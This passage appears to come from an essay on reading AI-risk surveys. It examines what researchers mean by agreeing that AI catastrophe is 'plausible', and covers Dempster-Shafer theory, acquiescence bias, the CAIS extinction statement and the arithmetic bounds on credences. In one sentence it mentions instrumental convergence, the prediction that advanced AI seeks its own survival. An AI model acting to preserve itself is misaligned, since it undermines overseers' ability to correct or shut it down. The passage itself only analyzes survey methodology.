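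Bensinger used two urns, but the same point can be made with one, in which ball 23 is black and the other 99 balls are divided equally among the three colors. Drawing ball 23 and drawing the black ball are then the same event, yet on his definition the event is plausible when he thinks of the balls by number but not when he thinks of them by color. No probability threshold can reproduce this difference, because his credence is 1% in both cases.

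Researchers have no agreed list of alternative futures for the coming century. Suppose one of them gives an AI catastrophe a credence of 10%. If the only alternative she considers is that no such catastrophe happens, that alternative is nine times as likely, and the catastrophe hardly looks like a leading candidate. If she divides the century into a dozen futures, none with a probability above 15%, the same 10% makes it one of the leading candidates. The survey item named no alternatives. So on Bensinger's account, the 36% measures how many researchers ranked the catastrophe among the leading candidates on whatever list they had in mind, and two people with the same credence could give opposite answers because one had a longer list.

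An anonymous forum commenter disagreed about the black ball, and thought it was exactly the kind of case that calls for "plausible". The word suggests that a "but" is coming, as in saying that drawing the black ball is plausible but unlikely. This commenter takes "plausible" and "possible" to mean nearly the same thing.

Others in the thread disagreed about which word is stronger. Kaj Sotala, who is not a native English speaker, thought "possible" suggests a higher probability than "plausible", and Adele Lopez, a native speaker, agreed. Several people thought "plausible" suggests the higher probability, as the raters in the small reading experiment seem to have done. A few forum users are too small a sample to show how common each usage is. But Habryka and Bensinger, who know the subject and each other's writing well, still misunderstood each other by a factor of at least 50.

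### What the evidence does not rule out

"Plausible" has a technical meaning in the theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. The theory separates randomness, such as how a die will land, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on its faces. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the theory to AI risk. Lohn argues that ignorance is the main problem in this field and that a single probability hides it.

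The theory replaces the single probability with two quantities. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and *Plausibility* is one minus the Belief that the claim is false. Lohn explains the difference with a courtroom example. A witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, which gives the jury a Belief of 80% in his guilt. The other 20% is the chance that her testimony is worthless, which is not evidence that he is innocent. With no other evidence, the Belief in his innocence is zero, so the Plausibility of his guilt is 100%.

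Lohn's main example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank. You know of only one star, so the Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If someone asks for a probability, you might answer 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. All three answers are reasonable, and they would be equal if you had seen every side.

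Lohn describes an expert on AI risk with three numbers that add up to one: her certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), her certainty that there won't (N), and her ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. He leaves out ignorance to calculate a probability, C/(C + N). The table applies this to the die and to some of his hypothetical experts. The 25% was a "concerned" group's estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 in an earlier forecasting study, and the 0.1% came from a group of skeptics.

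| Case | C (Belief) | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/3 | 4/6 |
| Concerned expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 0.25 |
| Concerned expert with great ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 0.997 |
| Skeptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.5005 |
| Concerned expert with the skeptic's Belief | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 0.9985 |

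The first two experts both give a probability of 25%. One has all the evidence she needs and thinks most of it points away from catastrophe. The other has almost no evidence in either direction, so she can rule out almost nothing, and her Plausibility for catastrophe is nearly one. In the last two rows, the experts' probabilities differ by a factor of 250, but their Plausibilities by only a factor of two. These two experts have equally strong evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it.

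The figure of 0.997 depends heavily on Lohn's formula for probability. By that formula, an expert with a tiny amount of evidence for catastrophe and none against it would have to assign it a probability of 100%, which can't be right. Another common rule divides the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. It gives the die a 42% chance of landing on a star, and gives the very ignorant expert a probability of about 50%, not 25%. Under this rule, someone with a credence of 25% can have a Plausibility of anything from 0.25 to 0.5. This range is much narrower than Lohn's, but still too wide to infer one number from the other.

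Assumptions about ignorance matter even more when an analyst combines several experts. Lohn imagines two who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, the combined Belief is 0.32 and the Plausibility is 1. If the experts are instead 85% and 80% certain that there will be no catastrophe, Dempster's rule for combining evidence gives 0.042 for both Belief and Plausibility. Another rule, which treats conflict between experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn admits that such varied results are an important shortcoming. He still wants policymakers to ask experts for probabilities and to question them about the evidence on each side.

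Probably few of the NLP researchers had this theory in mind, but many people say "plausible" when they mean "I can't rule it out", which is close to the technical sense. This everyday meaning also resembles what Kent wanted "possible" to mean. If respondents used the word this way, the 36% is the share who thought the case against catastrophe was too weak to rule it out. An optimist could easily agree with that, and so could someone who had never seen a good argument that a catastrophe would happen.

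Ignorance would then make people more likely to agree. A researcher who knew little about the risk should find a catastrophe highly plausible, and might stop agreeing once she had studied the reasons for doubt. But respondents who felt too ignorant to answer could say so, and Michael and colleagues excluded those answers from the percentage. Some of the people for whom a catastrophe was most plausible in Lohn's sense may therefore not count towards the 36%.

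### A path that someone can describe

Risk managers sometimes call a danger plausible when they can explain how it would come about. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding which dangerous AI capabilities to monitor most closely, sets five criteria. The first is that the risk must be plausible: "It must be possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm". Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. None of the five criteria sets a minimum probability. OpenAI considers the likelihood of harm later, when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough to release a model. This definition is from the April 2025 version, which OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

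American courts also separate plausibility from probability, but they ask for more than a path. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet customers accused the big regional phone companies of agreeing not to compete with each other. Their main evidence was that the companies had behaved alike, for example by staying out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the case could go on to discovery, the costly stage at which each side must hand over documents and other evidence.

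The Court held that the phone customers needed "plausible grounds" to infer an agreement, and that this did not "impose a probability requirement". A complaint can go ahead even if the judge thinks the facts will be very hard to prove and the chance of winning is remote. The Court repeated the point two years later in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). The customers still lost, because each company had good reasons of its own to stay out of the others' territories. The companies' behavior was consistent with a secret agreement but did not suggest one, so the Court found that the complaint stopped short of "the line between possibility and plausibility".

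The complaint would probably have passed a test like OpenAI's, because anyone could have described how the phone companies might have conspired. It failed because the Court also wanted facts that pointed to a conspiracy rather than an innocent explanation. This makes the Court's meaning of "plausible" closer to Bensinger's idea of contenders.

Under the weaker, causal-path meaning, the 36% is the share of researchers who thought someone could trace a route from AI decisions to a catastrophe. The item's wording, "could cause", encourages that reading. But novelists and filmmakers had been describing such routes for decades, and 64% of those who took a side still disagreed, so most of them must have wanted a route they found credible, or something more than a route. Under the courts' meaning, the 36% is the share who thought known facts pointed towards such a catastrophe. That would be more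 worrying, but it still wouldn't show that they thought a catastrophe was likely.

### Does anyone who has to act need a probability anyway?

The obvious objection to all these accounts is that people have to make decisions, and good decisions depend on probabilities. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on a safeguard that would halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The safeguard is worth the money, on average, if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%. The government can't work out whether the chance is above 0.2% just from learning that experts can picture the disaster or can't rule it out, but whether or not it buys the safeguard, it will be acting as though it knew.

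*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, similarly argues that a percentage gives a speaker 100 options, far more than ordinary words do. Alexander responds to the complaint that numbers suggest false precision by saying that people who often use probabilities tend to be well calibrated, meaning that things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. When the best forecasters say 23%, the event happens closer to 23% of the time than to 20%. He also doesn't think a probability has to convey how much the speaker knows.

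The objection also has a mathematical version, based on a result from the 1940s. The physicist Richard Cox showed that if you measure plausibility with a single number and want your reasoning to be consistent in certain ways, your numbers must follow the rules of probability. On that view, any alternative to probability is either probability under another name or inconsistent in some way. But Cox assumed that each claim has one number, so his result doesn't cover Shah's "plausible", which has no number, or Lohn's experts, who need two numbers for each claim.

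Shah agrees with much of the objection. He recommends using probabilities to make decisions and to advise people who won't follow the reasoning behind the advice. But he claims that "plausible" describes an earlier stage of thought, and that reaching a probability from there takes further steps. The NLP researchers were working through a list of 32 statements, not choosing a safeguard or advising a government, and some of them may never have taken those steps. The government's need for a number is a good reason to ask experts for one, but it doesn't show that they had already given one when they ticked "agree".

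Lohn's reply goes further, because he thinks ignorance itself should affect decisions. Suppose you can bet on one of two dice. The first has two stars and four blanks, and you have seen all six sides. The second is Lohn's die, with three sides hidden. If you estimate a one-third chance of a star for each, they are equally good for a single bet. But if you can pay to see another side before betting, it might be worth paying for the second die, while for the first you would learn nothing. Similarly, two governments that both put the risk of catastrophe at 25% might reasonably act differently if one has studied the problem thoroughly and the other has barely begun.

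A defender of probability can handle this case by giving a separate probability to each number of stars that the second die might have. So the example supports telling decision-makers more than one number, but doesn't show that they can manage without probabilities. Even the Supreme Court, which denied requiring any probability, asked for a "reasonable expectation" that discovery would turn up evidence. That standard is hard to understand without some idea of how likely discovery is to succeed.

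The objection therefore works as advice to governments but not as a way of interpreting the survey. If all respondents had shared one threshold, everyone who agreed would have had a higher credence than everyone who disagreed. Under the other meanings, someone who agrees can have a lower credence than someone who disagrees, even if both understand the word the same way. For example, if "plausible" means that one can picture a catastrophe, a researcher who can picture one and gives it a 1% probability will agree, while a colleague who can't picture one but gives it 10% will not.

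## What else can make an expert agree or disagree

Two experts who think AI catastrophe is equally probable and mean the same thing by "plausible" can still answer a survey differently. Survey questions and open letters are often about whether a risk deserves concern or priority, which depends on a person's values as well as on how probable she thinks the risk is. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read, and others reject a statement over a detail that has little to do with probability. Most measurements of these effects come from the general public, so applying them to AI experts takes some guesswork.

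### Concern about an "overstated" risk

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. Most of the 1,090 people invited had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with a neutral midpoint. Of the respondents, 77% agreed or strongly agreed that "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 43% agreed that "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

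The table gives the average ratings, where 1 means "strongly disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree".

| Statement | Agreed | All | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers should be concerned | 77% | 3.92 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Risks are generally overstated | 43% | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The two agreement shares add up to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least 20% of them agreed with both. The average industry respondent leaned towards agreeing with both. Safety researchers were far more concerned than any other group, but all nine averages Field published for them are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people.

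Someone can agree with both statements without contradicting herself. Whether the risk is overstated depends on what other people claim, and Field mentions public estimates ranging from effectively zero to 99%. Two researchers who both put the risk at 10% may therefore answer differently. One may be thinking of the 99% estimate and agree that the risk is overstated, while the other may be thinking of people who dismiss the risk and disagree. Both can believe that a 10% chance of catastrophe is a good reason for researchers to be concerned.

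Respondents also had different catastrophes in mind, since neither statement defines the catastrophe. In written comments, one named unethical corporations as the most pressing risk, and another worried about slow damage to society from fake news and growing inequality. That may help explain why 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "too far away to be worth worrying about". Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. A researcher who worries about fake news can be concerned about catastrophic risks without expecting AGI soon.

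Field describes the 77% as a consensus that catastrophic risks should be taken seriously. That is a fair description, but we can't tell from it whether the people who agreed thought the probability of catastrophe was nearer 1% or 50%.

### Priority at a credence of 1%

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction this century. Multiplying that by the roughly eight billion people alive gives 80 million expected deaths. She also thinks there is a 50% chance of a pandemic that kills 50 million people, which gives 25 million expected deaths. If she sets priorities by expected deaths, she should rank extinction from AI above the pandemic, even though she is 99% sure it won't happen. The ranking would stay the same as long as she put the chance of extinction above about 0.3%.

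A second researcher might have a credence of 30% and still not consider the risk a priority. Perhaps she believes that nobody knows how to reduce it, so money spent on preventing pandemics would save more lives. If both researchers answered a survey question about whether the risk should be a priority, the first would agree and the second would disagree, even though the second has a much higher credence.

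This matters for the best-known expert statement on the subject. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In a single sentence, they called on the world to make reducing the chance of human extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies.

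Anyone who signed sincerely must have thought that the chance of extinction was too high to ignore and that people could reduce it. The statement gives no probability or date, so someone who put the chance at 0.5% could sign it as honestly as someone who put it at 90%. Signatories also didn't have to believe that extinction from AI is as probable as nuclear war. The press release's headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", makes that misreading easy because it compares the sizes of the two risks, while the signatories compared only their priority.

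We also cannot use a list of signatures to calculate the share of experts who agree, because it omits those who declined to sign and those who never heard about it.

### A poll that asked both questions

A few days after the statement came out, Jamie Elsey and David Moss of the research organization Rethink Priorities asked American adults both what they thought of it and how likely they considered extinction. They polled 2,407 people online on June 2 and 3, 2023, and used a statistical model to estimate how the whole adult population would have answered. They estimated that 59% agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. They also estimated that half of adults would put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 15%. The average was higher, at 26%, because some people gave very high numbers, but the most common answer was about 1%.

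Elsey and Moss reported the two sets of answers separately, but the totals give minimums for how much they overlap. Only about half of adults gave a chance of 15% or more, but 59% agreed with the statement, so at least 9% agreed while giving a chance below 15%. Another 26% disagreed, but only 13% of adults put the chance of extinction at exactly zero, so at least half of those who disagreed thought there was some chance of extinction. The real overlaps could be much larger.

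The poll covers the public and is more than three years old, so we can't use it to infer what AI experts believe now. But it does show that people can agree that a risk deserves priority while giving it a low probability, and that those who disagree may still give it a probability above zero. An estimated 68% of adults also worried at most "only a little bit" in daily life about the negative effects of AI.

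Rethink Priorities had also asked about extinction two months earlier, but with verbal answer options. It estimated that 66% of adults considered extinction "not at all likely". If opinion didn't change between the surveys and the two questions were otherwise comparable, at least 16% of adults would call extinction "not at all likely" in one survey and give it a chance of 15% or more in the other. Elsey and Moss warn that people may not fully understand what their percentages imply, and that their answers could depend heavily on how the question is asked.

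In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a follow-up for Rethink Priorities, Moss and Sleegers (2023) sorted the reasons people gave for rejecting the statement. The most common, mentioned by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more, especially climate change. Only 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and some of them thought it might do harm in other ways. Others said AI was not a threat yet but might become one. Many of the 26% who disagreed, then, did not think extinction was impossible.

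### The tendency to agree

More than a hundred studies have found that some people tend to agree with almost any statement, according to *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010). Survey researchers call this tendency *acquiescence* and explain it in several ways. Some people may agree out of politeness. Others may assume that the researchers believe the statement and defer to them. Jon Krosnick, one of Saris's co-authors, has argued that people who take shortcuts through a questionnaire look more readily for reasons to accept a statement than for reasons to reject it. A reason to accept that a catastrophe is plausible is easy to find, because a single imagined scenario may be enough.

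To measure acquiescence, researchers show a statement to one group and its opposite to another. Without acquiescence, the share of the first group that agrees should equal the share of the second that disagrees. Using tests of this kind, Hill and Roberts (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, reported that acquiescence had inflated some estimates of what people believe by up to 50%. They stood by this finding after correcting a coding error in their 2023 paper of the same title. In one test, 53% of Americans accepted the claim that Donald Trump had refused, in a 2016 debate, to say whether he would concede if he lost. When others saw the opposite claim, only 32% rejected it.

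Hill and Roberts assume that acquiescence inflates agreement equally in both versions. If so, the true share is halfway between the two results, at about 42%, and the original wording overstated it by half of the 21-point gap.

In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) calculated the average gap across many such claims. It was about 15 points in Hill and Roberts's data and 12 points when Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 on the same online survey platform. On a second panel, known for more careful respondents, it was 5 points. Halving these gaps gives an overstatement of 2 to 7 points. If NLP researchers acquiesced to the same degree, their 36% agreement with the catastrophe item would have been 29% to 34% without acquiescence. But respondents saw that item in only one direction, so nobody knows whether they acquiesced that much.

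### Does the format measure opinions badly?

Saris and colleagues also object that disagreeing with an agree/disagree item can mean several things. Someone may disagree that she is "generally" happy because she is unhappy, or because she is always happy and finds "generally" too weak. The strength of an answer is ambiguous too, because some people use "strongly" for an extreme position and others for confidence in a moderate one. A researcher who is sure that a catastrophe has a 2% chance, and sure that 2% counts as plausible, might choose "agree". A colleague who puts the chance at 30%, but isn't sure whether that is enough, might choose "weakly agree".

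The alternative is an *item-specific* question, which asks directly about the quantity of interest. For example, a survey can ask how often doctors discuss treatments with their patients, with options from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always", instead of asking whether people agree that doctors usually do so. Saris and colleagues compared the two kinds of question in the European Social Survey. They gave each version a quality score from 0 to 1, the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences in opinion. This score is the product of two others, one for freedom from random error and one for freedom from distortion by the question format. An agree/disagree item on whether family doctors usually treat patients as equals scored 0.59 on the first and 0.68 on the second, for a quality of 0.40.

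The item-specific version of that question scored 0.76. For the question about discussing treatments, the agree/disagree version scored 0.37 and the item-specific version scored 0.74. Agree/disagree versions with "rarely" instead of "usually" scored even lower, at about 0.2. In a second experiment, people answered questions about their jobs. Item-specific versions scored about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for statements that people rated from "not at all true" to "very true".

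The item-specific version did worse on one question, which asked whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. It scored 0.21, while the agree/disagree version with "usually" scored 0.48. Saris and colleagues think this happened because respondents didn't know what doctors were hiding. Respondents also can't observe an AI catastrophe later this century, so an item-specific question about it might improve on the agree/disagree version by less than the other results suggest.

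These scores measure how well a question separates people with different opinions. A low score is a reason to distrust comparisons between individuals, but we can't use it to judge whether an agreement share such as 36% is too high or too low.

Other researchers have found fewer problems with the agree/disagree format. *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) compared the two kinds of question in the 2012 American National Election Study, using items on whether people feel they can influence politics. The agree/disagree versions were as reliable and valid as the alternatives, even among the people most likely to acquiesce. *Towards a Reconsideration of the Use of Agree-Disagree Questions*, a review by Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues, recommends item-specific questions for most purposes but reports mixed results. On validity, three studies favored item-specific questions, none favored agree/disagree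 items and six found no consistent difference. On reliability, five favored item-specific questions, two favored agree/disagree items and two were ties.

Acquiescence may also be a smaller problem than random error. Backström, Cernat and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement error when surveying issue positions*, twice asked 3,175 Finns to rate the same ten political proposals from good to bad, changing the answer scale in between. Random error accounted for 23% of the variation in answers, and acquiescence for very little. Because the survey didn't ask people to agree or disagree with statements, it is weak evidence of how much they acquiesce when asked to do so.

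The case for item-specific questions is good, though weaker than the European results alone suggest. The most important objection to the NLP survey's question is that respondents had to decide what "plausible" meant before answering, and that objection doesn't depend on these scores. An item-specific question would ask how probable catastrophe is.

### From the public to experts

Scientists may not be less prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, even though older studies found it most often among people with little education. The 2023 paper by Hill and Roberts seemed to confirm the older finding, but Cruz and colleagues noticed that the survey company had recorded the education of 14 respondents as −3105. Without those 14, the relationship reversed, and people with postgraduate degrees acquiesced the most.

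That pattern was probably an illusion, though it would be worrying for a survey of researchers if it were real. Cruz and colleagues found it again when they repeated the experiment on the original platform, but found no trace of it on the better panel. They concluded that some respondents on the original platform were inattentive or dishonest, and had claimed degrees they didn't have. People have less reason to invent a degree in a survey emailed to published researchers than in a paid online panel, so the 5-point gap from the better panel is probably more relevant. Education made no difference on that panel, so highly educated people weren't immune.

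Subject knowledge may matter more than degrees. If people agree by default when they don't know how to judge a statement, AI experts should do so less than the public on questions about their own work. But catastrophic risk is outside the daily work of most of them. In Field's survey, 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or only heard of it. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. We can only guess whether this unfamiliarity made them more likely to agree with statements about risk, because Field did not show different groups opposite versions of the same statement.

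The survey results rule out large numbers of people who agree automatically, but not a mild lean towards agreement among many. Only 17% of NLP researchers agreed with the statement about scaling up existing methods, so no more than about 17% of them can have been agreeing with everything. In Field's survey, the least popular statement, that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, also got 17% agreement.

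Even a mild lean towards agreement can mislead when researchers count how many people agree with two statements. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports that acquiescence can severely distort the relationship between two opinions, and even reverse its apparent direction. In the NLP survey, 23% agreed both that a catastrophe was plausible and that their field would do good. People who lean towards agreement would add to that figure, and to the 20% or more who agreed with both of Field's statements about catastrophic risk. The size of the bias varies between samples and subjects, so we can't subtract a standard amount.

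People can agree with two apparently opposite statements because they hold a moderate view, rather than out of acquiescence. *Why Do People Agree With Both Regular and Reversed Items?* points out that people in the middle of a scale can logically give the same answer to both, as someone of average height can deny being tall and deny being short. Field's respondents may likewise have held a moderate view of the risk, so that they could consistently be concerned about it and think it overstated.

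### Undecided respondents and disputed premises

A survey's answer options can also change the share who agree. The NLP survey had no neutral option. The Rethink Priorities poll had one, and 12% chose it when asked whether they agreed with the extinction statement, as did 18% when asked whether they supported it. Suppose 20% of the NLP researchers who took a side would have chosen a neutral option, and half of that 20% had answered "weakly agree". With a neutral option, agreement would have been 26% instead of 36%, even though nobody's credence had changed. The 20% is invented, and the survey gives no way to estimate the real figure.

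Offering a "not sure" option doesn't necessarily reduce acquiescence, though. Cruz and colleagues gave that option to a random subset of their respondents. On the better panel, the wording of a claim affected answers most when the option was available.

Respondents who reject a statement's premise, like the NLP researchers who wrote that AI systems make no decisions, have to express that objection through their answer too. In Field's survey, 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals or drives of their own. People with that view might reject a statement in which AI causes a disaster but still expect humans to cause one with AI. Other objections to a premise do reflect the respondent's probability. If an engineer disagrees that preventing extinction from AI should be a priority because she thinks it can't happen, her credence in it is close to zero.

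### What colleagues might think

An open letter is public, so people may sign or refuse partly because of how it will look. The organizers of the extinction statement wrote in its preamble that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, as quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). An online announcement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the Overton window, the range of views people can express in public without seeming extreme.

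An expert with a credence of 2% might have signed to make it easier for colleagues to discuss the risk, while another with a credence of 20% might have refused because she didn't want her name next to those of executives at companies that build AI. Both motives are conjecture, since the organizers explained only their own reasons, not those of the people who signed or refused.

Survey respondents have less reason to worry about appearances. Field collected no personal information, so colleagues could not see how anyone answered. But respondents can still try to influence the published result. An NLP researcher who wanted her peers to take catastrophic risks more seriously could have chosen "agree" to raise the percentage, and one who found the subject embarrassing could have chosen "disagree" to lower it.

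The NLP survey offers some indirect evidence about social pressure. Respondents guessed how many would agree that a catastrophe was plausible, and their average guess was almost exactly right. If many researchers had been hiding their concern from colleagues but admitting it in the survey, the average guess should have been too low. However, this comparison would miss people who were reluctant to admit concern even in a survey.

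## How much a percentage in agreement reveals about probabilities

Suppose everyone in the survey of NLP researchers used "plausible" to report a probability, had the same catastrophe in mind and answered without regard to politeness, priorities or reputation. Even then, we could learn little about their average credence from the fact that 36% agreed. Depending on where people set their thresholds for "plausible", the average could be anywhere from below 1% to 68%. We can use simple arithmetic to find these limits and see what extra information would narrow them.

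### When a person agrees

Person i has a credence p_i and a threshold t_i. She agrees if p_i is at least t_i and disagrees otherwise. The agreement share, A, is the proportion of people who agree. In the late train example, the woman agrees because her credence of 10% is above her threshold of 5%, while the man disagrees because his credence of 30% is below his threshold of 50%.

The model assumes that each person has one credence and one threshold and compares them without error. It also assumes that everyone judges the same event and that nothing else influences the answer. Since the 36% includes people who chose "weakly agree", a person's threshold is the lowest credence at which they would choose "weakly agree" or a stronger form of agreement.

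Real respondents break all these assumptions to some degree. But dropping an assumption can only add to the credences consistent with a given agreement share, so the model shows how much we could learn from the 36% in favorable conditions.

### If everyone had the same threshold

If every respondent called an event plausible at a credence of 10% or above, then the 36% who agreed have a credence of at least 10%, and the other 64% have a lower one. Because that 64% is more than half of respondents, the median credence, which is the middle one when all are ranked, is below 10%. In general, if fewer than half of respondents agree, the median is below the shared threshold. It could be anywhere from zero to just below the threshold.

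The mean is lowest if the 36 people who agree all have a credence of exactly 10% and the other 64 have a credence of zero. The credences then total 360 percentage points, so the mean is 3.6%. The mean is highest if the 36 are certain of a catastrophe and the other 64 are just below 10%. The total is then almost 4,240 points, and the mean is about 42%. In general, if a share A of people agree and everyone uses the same threshold t, the mean is at least A × t and at most A + (1 − A) × t.

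| Shared threshold | Median credence | Lowest possible mean | Highest possible mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | below 1% | 0.4% | 37% |
| 10% | below 10% | 3.6% | 42% |
| 50% | below 50% | 18% | 68% |

Moving the threshold from 1% to 50% multiplies the lowest possible mean by 50 but less than doubles the highest. The highest mean depends mostly on how confident the people who agree might be, which their agreement doesn't reveal. A mean of 36% is possible in every row, so someone who mistakes the agreement share for the average credence could be right by luck.

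The top of the range assumes that every researcher who agreed was certain of a catastrophe, which is implausible. We can lower it using respondents' other answers. About 23% of respondents agreed that a catastrophe was plausible and also expected NLP research to do the world good. If none of these optimists had a credence above 50%, then with a shared threshold of 10%, the highest possible mean falls from 42% to about 31%. This narrows the range considerably, but it depends on a guess about what optimists can believe.

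The mean credence also depends on the people who disagree. It is A times the average among those who agree, plus (1 − A) times the average among those who don't. Juster (1966), in *Predictions Based on Consumer Surveys*, split household purchases the same way. Surveys at the time asked people whether they planned to buy a car or another durable product in the coming months. Those who said yes were more likely to buy, but most purchases still came from households that hadn't said yes. Juster thought asking each household for its probability of buying, and averaging the answers, would predict sales better than counting the households with plans.

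The same can happen with credences. If the 64% of NLP researchers who disagreed had an average credence of 5%, they would add 3.2 percentage points to the overall mean. A reader who takes "disagree" to mean "no chance" would leave out those 3.2 points.

### If thresholds differ

People almost certainly have different thresholds for agreeing, since they attach very different probabilities to similar words. Suppose thresholds run from 1% to 50%. The mean credence is lowest, at 0.4%, if everyone who agrees has a threshold and a credence of 1% and everyone else has a credence of zero. It is highest, at 68%, if everyone who agrees is certain and everyone else has a threshold of 50% and a credence just below it.

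The median credence in this example must still be below 50%. Nobody has a threshold above 50%, so the 64% who disagreed must all have credences below 50%. If the model and this range of thresholds are right, most of these researchers thought a catastrophe was less likely than not. The median could be as low as zero.

Suppose 36% of researchers at a conference in Lisbon agree that AI catastrophe is plausible, and so do 36% at a conference in Osaka. In Lisbon, everyone thinks the probability of catastrophe is 2%, but 36% call anything above 1% plausible and the rest require at least 10%. In Osaka, everyone requires at least 10%, but 36% think the probability is 60% and the rest think it is 0.1%.

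The mean credence is 2% in Lisbon and about 22% in Osaka, which is about eleven times as high. But the median is 2% in Lisbon and 0.1% in Osaka, so the typical researcher is 20 times as worried in Lisbon. The headline "36% of researchers find a catastrophe plausible" would be equally accurate for both conferences. If the organizers had asked whether a catastrophe was more likely than not, 36% of the researchers in Osaka would have agreed, compared with none in Lisbon.

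Economists have a similar problem when they infer people's motives from their choices. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. The economist Charles Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, imagines six types of proposer, each combining one of two motives with one of three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six types offer half, but two of those four care only about their own winnings and offer half because they expect the other player to reject a smaller share.

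An expert may agree that AI catastrophe is plausible because they think it's likely, or because they call even unlikely events plausible. Similarly, someone who offers an even split in an ultimatum game may be generous or may fear that a lower offer would be rejected. Manski recommends that researchers ask people directly for their probabilities instead of inferring them from their choices.

### Sampling error is a small part of the uncertainty

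A poll's margin of error covers the luck of who happened to be in the sample. If the 327 NLP researchers had been a random sample, the margin on the 36% would be about 5 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 327)), so the true share who agree would probably be between 31% and 41%. The real margin is harder to state because the researchers were volunteers.

Sampling error adds little to our uncertainty about credences. With a shared threshold of 10%, the mean credence lies between 3.6% and 42% if exactly 36% agree. Allowing for the margin of error widens this range to between 3.1% and 47%. A bigger survey with the same question would narrow it only slightly. Even if all 6,323 eligible researchers had answered and 36% had agreed, the range would still be 3.6% to 42%.

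### When a change in agreement means a change in credence

It may be enough to know whether experts are becoming more worried, even if we can't tell how worried they are. Suppose the same people answered the same question again, and agreement rose from 36% to 46%. At least 10% of them must have switched from disagreeing to agreeing, and if nobody's threshold for agreeing had moved, those people must have raised their credence.

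Their average credence could still have fallen. If the threshold for agreeing was 10%, ten people in every 100 might have moved from 9% to 11% and begun to agree, while ten others dropped from 90% to 50% and still agreed. The first change would raise the mean by 0.2 percentage points and the second would lower it by 4.

Most repeated surveys question different people each time. If everyone in both surveys has the same threshold, a higher agreement share still means that more people have a credence at or above it. If thresholds vary, we can compare the shares only if thresholds are distributed the same way in both surveys and are unrelated to people's credences. In that case, if we rank each survey's respondents from lowest credence to highest, people in the survey with more agreement must have higher credences than people at the same relative position in the other survey for at least some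 part of the ranking.

But thresholds may well move as public debate changes. Michael and colleagues think that answers to their survey reflect something between sincere belief and signaling, since a person may agree or disagree to show where she stands relative to what her field takes for granted. A researcher whose credence stays at 5% might agree that a catastrophe is plausible when most of her colleagues dismiss the subject, to set herself apart from them. A few years later, when prominent scientists give much higher figures, she might disagree for the same reason. If enough researchers did the same, agreement would fall without anyone becoming less worried.

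Thresholds could also fall. If "plausible" became a routine word in discussions of AI risk, some people might start using it for smaller chances. If one researcher in ten lowered their threshold from 10% to 1% while their credence stayed at 5%, agreement would rise from 36% to 46%.

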